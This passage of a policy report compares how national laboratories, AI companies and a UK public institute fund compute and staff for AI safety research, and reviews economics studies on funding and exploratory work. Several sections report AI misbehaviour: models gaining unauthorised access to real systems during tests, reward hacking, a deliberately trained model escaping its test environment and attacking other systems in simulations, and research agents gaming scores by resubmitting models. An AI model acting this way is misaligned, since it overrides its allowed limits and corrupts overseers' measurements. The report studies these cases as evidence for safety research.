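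These programmes are open to research on AI methods. In 2024, one ALCC project received 130,720 GPU node-hours on Perlmutter, plus time on other machines, to study federated learning (DOE Office of Science, *Current Awards*). In federated learning, several computers train a shared model without pooling their data. A JPMorgan Chase team won INCITE time for 2026 to study a quantum algorithm. An interpretability team could apply on similar grounds, but it would compete with projects that simulate fusion reactors or design drugs, whose value to the department is easier to explain.

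The Genesis Mission may eventually add another route. In December 2025, the department announced more than $320 million in awards to start building a national AI platform for science, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The announcement didn't include a way for researchers to apply for computing time on the platform, so teams can't yet plan to use it.

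### Waiting in Aurora's queues

Before a team that wins an allocation can use the shared machine, each of its institutions has to sign a user agreement. A scientist then submits each run as a *job*, stating how many nodes it needs and for how long, and the job waits in a queue until enough nodes are free.

The table gives the main limits in ALCF's *Running Jobs on Aurora*. ALCF is the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which operates the machine.

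| Queue | Nodes per job | Longest run | Limit on jobs |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Debug | 1–2 | 1 hour | One per user, running or waiting |
| Debug-scaling | 2–256 | 1 hour | One per user, running or waiting |
| Capacity | 1–16 | 7 days | Two running per user |
| Production, small | 256–1,024 | 12 hours | Ten running or gaining priority per project |
| Production, medium | 1,025–1,999 | 18 hours | Ten running or gaining priority per project |
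| Production, large | 2,000–10,624 | 24 hours | Ten running or gaining priority per project |

The smallest production job on Aurora uses 256 nodes, or 1,536 GPUs. A scientist who needs one GPU therefore cannot use most of the machine's 10,624 nodes. Her jobs can run in the capacity queue, but that queue can occupy only 512 nodes at once, less than 5% of the total.

Large jobs also get higher priority under ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*. At the start of most weeks, Argonne holds a "Big Run Day", when it moves the largest jobs forward if their owners submitted them by 6 p.m. on Sunday. Priority also depends on the type of project. Short jobs gain priority faster while they wait, though.

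Argonne has a good reason for these rules. A job that needs 5,000 nodes can't start until that many are free at once. If the scheduler kept giving free nodes to small jobs, the large job might never start. Small jobs can run on many other computers, but only a few machines in the world can run the largest simulations.

Other machines have looser rules. On Polaris, an older Argonne system, production jobs must use at least 10 nodes, according to ALCF's *Running Jobs on Polaris*. Another Polaris queue runs jobs of one to 10 nodes for up to 72 hours, but Argonne can stop them at any time to make room for urgent work. NERSC also runs small jobs, but it limited one call for proposals to projects that use at least 256 GPU nodes or 512 CPU nodes at once (NERSC's *Call for Proposals for High-Impact Science at Scale on Perlmutter*).

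ALCC will take back some of the unused hours from projects that use their allocations slowly, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. On 1 November 2026, a project that has used less than 10% of its allocation will lose a quarter of its unused hours. On 1 March 2027, a project that has used less than 25% will lose half of its unused hours.

Suppose an interpretability team wins 100,000 node-hours and uses 8,000 of them on small experiments in the first four months. In November it loses 23,000 of the remaining 92,000. By March it has used 15,000 in total and has 62,000 left, so it loses another 31,000. That leaves 31,000 for any large experiment the team then decides to run. The team can ask for an exemption, but only in writing and a week before each reduction, when it may not yet know what it needs the hours for.

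Argonne favors projects that run large jobs and use their time early. An INCITE or ALCC project that has used up its allocation can keep running jobs at normal priority until it reaches 125% of that allocation, but only if the jobs use at least a fifth of the machine and run in the first 11 months of the project's allocation year. After the allocation runs out, the project's smaller production jobs go to a low-priority queue.

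### An afternoon's experiments and a planned sweep

The researcher studying refusals runs perhaps a dozen experiments, each depending on the one before. If each takes 20 minutes on one GPU, she needs four hours of computing. If each also waits three hours in a queue, the dozen take 40 hours, or a working week. A longer maximum run time wouldn't help, because she spends 36 of those hours waiting.

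A researcher can avoid most of the waits by requesting one node for eight hours and running all her experiments inside that job. The node counts against her allocation even while she is thinking, but eight node-hours is a tiny part of most awards. The harder problem is that she can't choose when the job starts. If it starts at 2 a.m., she has to get up or waste the node time.

Aurora's debug queue may let her start sooner, but each job can last only an hour and she can have only one at a time. She could also ask Argonne to reserve nodes for a particular afternoon if she gives at least five working days' notice. At Oak Ridge, OLCF reviews requests for reserved nodes or higher priority once a week. These arrangements work for a demonstration on a known date, but she had no warning of the French result.

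Aurora is much better suited to a planned sweep, in which a team runs the same experiment many times with different settings. Suppose a team wants to train *sparse autoencoders* on an open language model with 48 layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list, which can be easier to interpret than the raw numbers. Trying 32 settings on each layer would take 1,536 training runs.

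If each run fits on one GPU and takes up to 12 hours, the whole sweep fits exactly into the smallest production job, which uses 256 nodes for 12 hours, or 3,072 node-hours. The team can state this in its proposal, test a few runs in advance and submit the job on a Sunday evening. On a single eight-GPU computer, the same sweep would take up to 96 days.

The team may have to adapt its code before running the sweep, because most interpretability software works best on Nvidia's GPUs and Aurora has Intel's. It also has to save its work regularly, since ALCF warns users that node failures are "a fact of life" on Aurora.

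### What a million node-hours could support

A University of Michigan team won 1,000,000 node-hours on Aurora for 2026 to build AI models for materials research. Each node has six GPUs, so the award comes to 6 million GPU-hours, or about 685 GPUs running nonstop for a year. The award is about 1% of what Aurora could supply if every node ran all year.

With the same allocation, an interpretability team could repeat the sparse autoencoder sweep 325 times. For example, it could run the sweep on 325 copies of an open model, saved at different points in training, and look for when the patterns behind refusal first appear. Small experiments on the finished model can't show this directly. The team would also need people to examine half a million trained autoencoders, or software to do most of that work.

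The million node-hours would be far more than the researcher's small experiments would need. If she used a whole node for four hours on 250 afternoons a year, she would need 1,000 node-hours, or 0.1% of the award.

NERSC's AI awards are closer to the right size for a small interpretability team. Their 10,000 node-hours equal 40,000 GPU-hours, enough for ten people to each use a four-GPU node every afternoon for a year. A team that wins one is therefore more likely to be limited by its scientists' time or by queue waits than by node-hours.

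### Laboratory clusters and commercial cloud

Many laboratories also have smaller clusters for their own staff. A laboratory can pay for a cluster through overhead and let its scientists use it without a separate bill, or charge each project for the hours it uses. A research group can also buy nodes for a shared cluster and get priority on them, while other groups use them when they are idle. Scientists don't have to go through the department's national competitions to use any of these clusters, so they may be able to start much sooner.

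A team could also buy its own server. One with eight GPUs, running continuously, supplies about 70,000 GPU-hours a year, more than NERSC's AI award. The project pays the purchase price and any overhead on it, and its members then wait only for each other. But the project pays for the server even in months when nobody needs it, and a sponsor may ask why the team can't use a machine the laboratory already owns.

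Commercial cloud companies charge by the hour, and a team can often start within minutes once the laboratory has approved the account. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for a GPU similar to Perlmutter's, the 40,000 GPU-hours in the NERSC award would cost $80,000. Fermilab's overhead on purchases would raise the total to about $104,000 at the 2020 rate, or about $84,000 at the planned 2021 rate. Either total is roughly a quarter of the $378,000 that a Fermilab scientist cost a sponsor for a year.

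For small experiments, the cloud may be cheaper than waiting for free hours. At the same Fermilab rates, a scientist who loses an eight-hour day to a queue costs her sponsor about $1,680, which would buy 840 cloud GPU-hours before overhead. She can do other work while she waits if she has another funded project or another part of the same project to work on.

Few laboratory projects could afford to rent cloud GPUs for a large sweep. At $2 an hour, the Michigan team's 6 million GPU-hours would cost $12 million before overhead, although Aurora's GPUs aren't directly comparable with those in the cloud. Most projects would therefore have to enter the department's annual competitions or run a smaller study.

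The laboratory bills cloud time to a charge code, as it bills working hours, so the French experiment would still have to fit the scope of a funded project.

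## How centrally funded teams pay for safety research

At an AI company, the researcher studying refusals could run the French experiment without finding a sponsor. But she would still need GPUs, and her team would compete for them with the teams that train the next model and run the company's products.

The company's money comes from customers and investors. Executives decide how many people a team may hire and how much computing it may use. A team can get plenty of one and little of the other, much as a laboratory team can win research money without getting any time on a supercomputer.

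### How OpenAI divides its computing

In a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months and rank them. The ranking guides how much computing each project gets. OpenAI had about 500 research staff at the time, or one project for every one or two people.

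Two executives can't study 300 projects closely, since even ten minutes on each would take 50 hours. A laboratory's reviewers probably read each proposal more carefully, but an OpenAI researcher who does badly in one ranking waits at most two months for the next. Mark Chen said that the hardest decisions were about projects the company couldn't fund at the time, and that researchers were creative about making backroom deals for GPUs.

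By June 2026, OpenAI was concentrating its computing on fewer projects. In another interview, Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Mark Chen described three main research groups. One handles pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Another handles reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The third handles alignment, getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour after pretraining. Each group puts three to five large projects into the company's research plan. OpenAI gives those projects large blocks of computing and gives managers flexible pools to use on ideas they believe in.

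Under this system, the refusal researcher could probably run her afternoon's experiments on computing her team already had. For a sweep across hundreds of GPUs, she might need to persuade her manager to use the flexible pool. If she needed thousands of GPUs for months, her project would have to become one of her group's three to five priorities. Because the same group does post-training, her project might compete with one to make ChatGPT more helpful.

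Mark Chen runs this process, so he has reason to describe it favourably. He said several ideas from individual researchers had become core parts of the research plan, but he didn't say how many safety projects OpenAI had turned down.

### Compute per researcher

AI companies sometimes compete for staff by advertising how much computing each researcher gets. The calculation is simple:

*compute per researcher = research compute in a year ÷ research staff in that year*

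The two numbers are hard to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing for research and development cost $5 billion in 2024, with about $2 billion for research and the rest for training. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how OpenAI separates them. The figures cover renting computers from cloud companies, not building data centres.

The table divides these costs by the 500 research staff Mark Chen mentioned, and then by 1,000 in case his figure leaves out engineers who also use research computing. The last column assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

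| What the estimate counts | Compute cost | Staff | Cost per researcher | GPUs running all year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All research and development | $5 billion | 500 | $10 million | 570 |
| Research only | $2 billion | 500 | $4 million | 230 |
| All research and development, more staff | $5 billion | 1,000 | $5 million | 285 |

These estimates combine spending from 2024 with a headcount from late 2025. OpenAI probably had fewer researchers in 2024, so the true figure for that year would be higher. Even the lowest estimate is more than ten times the $378,000 that a sponsor would have paid for a year of a Fermilab scientist's time. OpenAI probably spends far more on computing for each researcher than it spends on employing most of them.

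A company's average computing budget per researcher doesn't show how much its safety team receives. Much of the computing goes to a few very large training runs, and executives divide the rest by priority, not headcount. Suppose a company has $5 billion of research computing and 500 researchers, an average of $10 million each. An equal share for a safety team of 25 would be 5% of the computing. If the team received 1%, each member would have $2 million, and if it received 20%, each would have $40 million.

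Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called having “basically the most compute per researcher” a strategic advantage, according to AI News. The Information, which interviewed him, thought he was implying that Meta could offer researchers more computing power than its competitors. He had an obvious reason to make the claim, since he was trying to hire researchers from OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic at the time.

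SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, gave the claim some outside support in July 2025. Its analysts expected Meta's training compute to rival OpenAI's and thought Meta was on its way to having an extremely high number of GPUs per researcher. But that forecast covered the whole company, and Meta could also raise its average by employing fewer researchers, without giving a safety team any more GPUs.

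### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety research. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the share it was promised, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI gave the team a much smaller share through its ordinary computing budget, which it reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing between reviews, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests.

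Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been “struggling for compute”. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it got worse after OpenAI's board briefly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but one said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

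According to Tech Brew's summary from April 2026, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team got around 1% to 2% of computing, on the company's oldest hardware.

OpenAI's wording made the promise hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The pledge also covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was growing fast. If its computing tripled in the next year, the team would be due less than 2% of the new total under the 5% reading. A promise of a fixed number of GPU-hours each quarter would have been much easier to enforce.

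Superalignment may still have had a lot of computing by laboratory standards. If 25 people shared 1% of a $5 billion budget, each would have a million GPU-hours a year at $2 an hour. The special AI awards at Berkeley Lab's computing centre offer up to 40,000 GPU-hours for a whole project. This comparison is very rough because it applies a 2024 budget to a team that closed in May of that year. But it suggests that the team had enough computing for small experiments like those in this report's refusal example, and lacked it for the experiments it wanted to do, such as work on very large models.

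OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining staff to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they would emphasize testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones. In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI described the 20% commitment as covering AI safety in general, which lets the company count work by many more teams.

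More safety researchers left over the following months, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI still has alignment researchers, and Mark Chen has said they belong to one of its three main research groups. It has also begun to fund alignment research elsewhere. In early 2026, it pledged £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) to a British government programme, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is less than the table's highest estimate of what one OpenAI researcher's computing costs in a year.

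### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

Anthropic used the same kind of central control in 2026 to move people towards safety work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's security team became worried in early April that the risks were growing faster than its defences. The company's new models were valuable enough that well-funded attackers would want to steal them, and its staff were using large numbers of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own.

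The company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to security and safeguards against misuse. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

A national laboratory would find it very hard to have 150 scientists spend three months on a security problem that their sponsors hadn't funded. The scientists' time would cost about $14 million at Fermilab's 2020 rates, roughly half of Berkeley Lab's research fund for fiscal year 2025. The laboratory would have to find the money in overhead or persuade dozens of sponsors to pay.

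The reassignment is good evidence that a company can act quickly, but it mostly strengthened security, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would move 150 people to interpretability. It also didn't prevent the next problem. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run in another organisation's environment. The company admitted that its spring effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

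Anthropic also interrupted its model training several times during the year. In February, it discarded three days of training on a new model after noticing signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to earn a reward without doing the task. In April, it stopped changing its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and put them back only after fixing them. After the July disclosures, it paused the riskier tasks for several weeks.

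The company then studied whether faulty tasks could explain behaviour like that in the summer's incidents. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. An outside team couldn't easily have run this experiment, because it required the company's own training tasks and one of its large models.

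Some of the simulations copied an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August. Anthropic published its results very quickly, 27 days later on 31 August, although it may have started training the model before 4 August. By comparison, the Department of Energy took 82 days just to choose the winners of its first Genesis Mission competition.

Incidents can also shift a central budget towards whatever went wrong most recently. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had built new systems to monitor their models. OpenAI's tool is meant to alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes and to pause the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. These tools are useful, but the engineers who build them can't spend the same weeks on slower research, such as studying how models represent refusal.

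Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out some of the company's longer-term priorities in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company expects many of the goals to need people from many departments. Publishing the goals makes it easier for outsiders to notice if the company abandons one, though the company sets them itself and can change them.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

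A company can also give research work to its own models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. Kirchner works at Anthropic.

The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these agents proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 GPU and received a score. The agents could read each other's results before trying again.

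The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed:

*share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)*

If a model went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test, the method closed half of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the shares from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the model's score on only the easiest test. They also kept one test hidden from the agents and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

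The agents improved all ten behaviours, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The leading methods also beat the untrained models on all ten hidden tests. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favoured the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to produce an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one.

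The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Anthropic says they didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but in the paper, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the failures. These drops were within the margin of error, and the researchers acknowledge that their check could rule out a collapse but not a smaller change.

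The main experiments were cheap. The researchers put an agent's cost at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. For each failure, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Training and scoring 150 methods would add $600, assuming each took an hour of GPU time at $4 an hour. The ten failures would cost about $16,000, or two weeks of a Fermilab scientist's time at the 2020 rates. This estimate leaves out the larger models, the extra checks and the salaries of the people who designed the study.

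A laboratory team with a modest cloud account could therefore afford to repeat most of the study, and Anthropic has released the software. Paying staff to build and check the system in the first place would be harder, because that work probably took months and came before there were any results to show a sponsor.

Another part of the study depended on access that only Anthropic had. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of the company's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The test covered only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that a weaker model can replace the rest of the company's alignment work.

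The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance. None of these became a reported result. A model that tried harder to hide its cheating might be more difficult to catch.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a more basic reason for caution, which is that much alignment research has no test that can tell a good answer from a bad one. Agents could produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice, and a company could then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and chose failures that already have tests partly to avoid it. A centrally funded company could still be tempted to put more of its budget into problems that agents can score easily, and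 less into questions like whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones.

### Products, executives and publication

Safety teams share a budget with products that bring in money. Brockman said that a popular OpenAI product took computing power away from research, which Gizmodo wrote sounded like an excuse for falling behind competitors. OpenAI argues that more computing power leads to better products and more revenue, which can pay for more computing power. This may be true over several years, but it doesn't help a safety team that loses its GPUs during a product launch.

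A team may also depend on one executive for access to computing power. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with enough influence to win arguments about computing. He had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back. The team had lost the person who could get it GPUs, although its research was no less useful than before.

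A laboratory scientist can lose a sympathetic programme manager in the same way, but if she has an award, it usually comes with a written scope, a budget and an end date. Superalignment had a public promise from OpenAI that nobody outside the company could enforce. When Leike resigned two days after Sutskever's departure, OpenAI told about 25 people that their team no longer existed. They kept their jobs, which laboratories cannot always guarantee when a project ends, but lost their shared research programme.

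A company can also decide what its researchers publish. Mark Chen told Latent Space that failed projects still produce valuable write-ups, but a company has no duty to release them. If a company doesn't publish the failure of an interpretability method, a laboratory team may spend a year discovering the same thing. Outsiders also can't always check the work a company does publish. They can repeat the agents' experiments on small open models, but not the test on Anthropic's early version of Opus 4.8.

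Until 2024, OpenAI also made departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company and allowed it to take back shares they had already earned. Altman said he had been unaware of the provision on shares, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork. The provision may still have discouraged people from describing how OpenAI treated its safety teams, and Kahn's sources wouldn't give their names partly because they feared losing their shares.

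### A public institute with a central budget

Governments can also fund researchers centrally. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models before companies release them and studies how to make them safer. The institute, which describes itself as “like a startup in the government”, has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

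The institute has hired people from AI companies, universities and nonprofits. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Irving and other researchers have also warned about undetected errors in automated alignment work.

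The institute's whole budget, divided among 100 technical staff, would be £660,000 each. The real figure is lower because the institute has more than 100 technical staff and also pays for policy staff, operations and grants. Still, the estimate suggests that its budget per researcher is not far from what an American laboratory charges, even without counting public supercomputers.

The institute has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. That figure covers the whole programme, so dividing it by 100 staff would greatly overstate what each researcher can use. The UK government has also promised it dedicated computing. The institute's scientists could still have to wait for GPUs, but they shouldn't have to compete for them on equal terms with physicists and chemists.

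Public money therefore doesn't have to come with a separate sponsor for each project. The institute's managers can start studying a new risk within its general purpose without asking a programme office for a new budget line. They still depend on ministers for next year's money. The institute also needs companies to cooperate before it can test unreleased models, and a company such as OpenAI could refuse.

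The institute also funds research outside government through its Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI. A company that helps fund the programme might expect gentler treatment when the institute tests its models, so the institute needs to keep funders out of decisions about grants and test results.

The institute's work already helps researchers elsewhere. For example, Chen and colleagues ran their behavioural tests on Inspect, the institute's free software. But a university researcher who wants money from the Alignment Project still has to write a proposal and wait for approval, as a laboratory scientist with a new idea does.

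## What studies show about funding rules and exploratory research

Economists have studied how rules on pay and funding affect how willing people are to try something that will probably fail. Most of their evidence comes from university biologists and volunteers in hour-long experiments. Some of this evidence applies fairly well to a laboratory scientist running short experiments on a language model, but some hardly applies.

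### Why a researcher sticks to a familiar method

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who has two attempts at a task. On each attempt she can use a familiar method, try a new one or avoid working.

Suppose an interpretability researcher has two attempts at explaining a model's behaviour. Her usual method works 50% of the time. She gives a new method a 40% chance of working, but one success would convince her that it works 90% of the time. If she uses her usual method twice, she can expect 1.0 successes. If she tries the new method first, then repeats it if it succeeds or returns to her usual method if it fails, she can expect 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.06 successes.

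Trying the new method costs her 0.1 of a success on the first attempt and gains her 0.16 on the second, because she can act on what she learned. In Manso's model, it is worth trying the new method first if

*n ≥ p − p(q − p) ÷ (1 + q − p)*

where *n* is the new method's initial chance of success, *p* is the familiar method's chance, and *q* is the new method's chance after one success. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.36. She should therefore try the new method even if she thinks it has only a 36% chance of working.

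Exploring is more worthwhile when a researcher runs more experiments. If she runs 12 and chooses her method for the other 11 after seeing the first result, she still gives up 0.1 on the first but gains 0.16 on each of the others, or 1.76 in total. Her team gains even more if her colleagues can use the method too.

When an employer sees only a worker's results, rewarding success on the first attempt encourages her to use the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed at first. The cheapest contract that gets her to explore therefore pays nothing for an early success. It rewards two successes in a row, or a success that follows a failure, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

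Sometimes the employer should pay the researcher for an early failure. This depends on whether an early failure or two successes is better evidence that she tried the new method. In the example, a researcher who explores succeeds twice 36% of the time, compared with 25% for one who sticks to the familiar method. She fails on the first attempt 60% of the time, compared with 50%. Two successes are the better evidence, so the employer rewards those. If the new method nearly always failed at first, an early failure could be better evidence.

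Manso also showed that an employer who can promise pay for only one period at a time has to spend more to get exploration, and sometimes can't get it at all. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes a worker towards the method she already knows.

A laboratory scientist's salary doesn't depend on the result of any single experiment, so these contracts don't translate directly. But her next charge code may depend on what she can show a sponsor by December, which gives her a similar reason to avoid risky work. The model isn't limited to long projects or physical experiments, but it assumes that she can tell whether an attempt worked, which is often hard in interpretability. For example, a pattern that seems to explain a language model's refusals may have more to do with English vocabulary.

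Central funding doesn't guarantee exploration either. Manso describes a central fund at Bank of America that paid for experiments in 25 branches, so that a failed trial wouldn't hurt a division's budget. The bank told the team running the experiments to expect 30% to fail, but only 10% did in the first year. The team's leader explained, "We are trying to sell ourselves to the bank." A safety team that depends on executives for its GPUs could easily become just as cautious.

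### A lemonade stand with five pay schemes

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory on volunteers at Harvard Business School. Each person ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price, colour and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling expensive green lemonade in the business district, the only location he had tried. The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade at a school, but anyone who moved there had to change at least two other things before earning as much as the manager had.

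The researchers randomly assigned people to different pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | People | Rounds 1–10 spent away from the business district | Finished at the school |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from rounds 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Half the profits from rounds 11–20, but the game ends after round 10 if early profits are low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
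| The same rule, with a payment if the game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

People who earned nothing from the first ten rounds explored the most and were twice as likely to finish at the school as people who shared in the profits from the start. They also made the highest average profits, at 111 units of the game's currency per round. People on a fixed wage averaged 102, and people who shared in the profits from the start averaged 96.

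Of these schemes, the fixed wage is closest to a central budget that doesn't depend on results. People on it lost no pay by exploring, but they took less care. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 seconds for people paid on the last ten rounds. Only 55% kept careful records, compared with 82%. Freedom from early judgement therefore worked best when people were also rewarded for later success.

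The threat of ending the game early removed most of the benefit. Ederer and Manso set the profit threshold low enough that participants could pass it without exploring, and many chose to do that. A nine-month research award with a midpoint review could have a similar effect if reviewers prefer good numbers to informative failures.

A payment for people whose game ended early restored some of the exploration. The evidence that the payment helped people find the school is weaker, because the table's last column leaves out everyone whose game ended after ten rounds, which was 18% of people without the payment and 27% with it. When the researchers looked at everyone's location after the first ten rounds, the payment made no statistically significant difference.

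The game gave players 20 quick attempts and a result after each, so it looks more like an afternoon of small experiments on a language model than like a biology grant. But players saw exactly how much they had earned, and interpretability experiments seldom give such an exact measure of success. Players also earned an average of about $24 for an hour's work, whereas a scientist has a salary and a career. She may care more about the question itself, which would make her bolder, or more about her next contract, which would make her more cautious.

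A replication might show how reliable the original numbers are. In *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (2025), Huang, Jiang and Li registered a plan to repeat the game with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. In March 2026, the registry listed the trial as ongoing, with no results and an end date of 15 April. Even a successful replication would not show whether the effect holds for professional scientists.

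### Longer and looser funding for biologists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same effect among working scientists. They studied biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, had chosen as investigators. HHMI appoints a scientist for five-year terms and lets her choose her research. It tolerates early failure, and if it does not renew her appointment, it phases out her money over two years. A standard NIH grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a project the scientist has described in advance.

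The researchers compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. HHMI chooses some of the best biologists in the country, so a comparison with the average NIH grantee would be misleading. The researchers gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records were most like those of the HHMI investigators, then compared how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

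HHMI support raised a scientist's total number of papers by an estimated 39% and the number in the most cited 1% by an estimated 96%. HHMI investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment.

The HHMI investigators' share of weak papers stayed about the same, since their weak papers increased by nearly as much as their papers overall. If HHMI had simply picked scientists who were about to do better work anyway, one would expect that share to fall, so the result fits the idea that the investigators took more risks. But the increase in weak papers isn't proof, because scientists who publish more also tend to publish more weak papers.

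The comparison also can't separate the effects of the different parts of HHMI's support. An investigator gets a longer appointment, more freedom, generous funding, a gentler end to her support, and prestige that helps her recruit good students. HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that didn't show up in publication records. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true. It doubts that a programme for a small elite would work as well on a larger scale, and notes that Azoulay was also unsure about this.

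The result transfers only partly to a national laboratory. Like laboratory staff, HHMI investigators are salaried employees, though they work at universities. But unlike most laboratory scientists, they run their own research groups and had outstanding records when HHMI chose them. They also did biology, where an idea can take years to test, so a five-year appointment protected them through a long period without results. A computational scientist who can test an idea in a day may need much less time, perhaps a year without being asked for a demonstration.

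### Competition and seniority in Japan

HHMI's scientists competed hard for their places and then had a lot of freedom. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) distinguishes funding that scientists compete for from funding they receive without applying, such as government block grants to universities. How scientists get money is separate from what they may do with it, so a laboratory could still make them compete for funding but give them more freedom after an award.

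Wang, Lee and Walsh's 2018 paper *Funding model and creativity in science* compared competitive project funding with internal block funding in Japan. Project funding was associated with more novel research than block funding among senior and male researchers, but with less novel research among junior and female researchers.

The researchers think selection panels are less receptive to unusual ideas from lower-status scientists, which discourages those scientists from pursuing such ideas. A junior scientist might also propose something safe because a rejection would hurt her more. Either explanation would produce the same pattern. Neither is certain, because the researchers observed who had which funding and didn't assign it. A senior scientist with a competitive grant may have been doing more novel work before receiving it.

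Based on the Japanese evidence, a laboratory that replaced all its competitions with steady internal money might get bolder work from its junior staff but more conventional work from its senior staff. The HHMI comparison can't test this, because nearly everyone in it already had high status.

This matters for interpretability because the field is young, and the person at a laboratory who knows it best may well be a postdoc. The Genesis Mission call would have kept most postdocs from leading a proposal. A laboratory has no close equivalent of a Japanese university's block funding, because its scientists compete even for LDRD money. Central funding at an AI company is closer to block funding, but a junior researcher there may also need a senior colleague's support to get a large number of GPUs.

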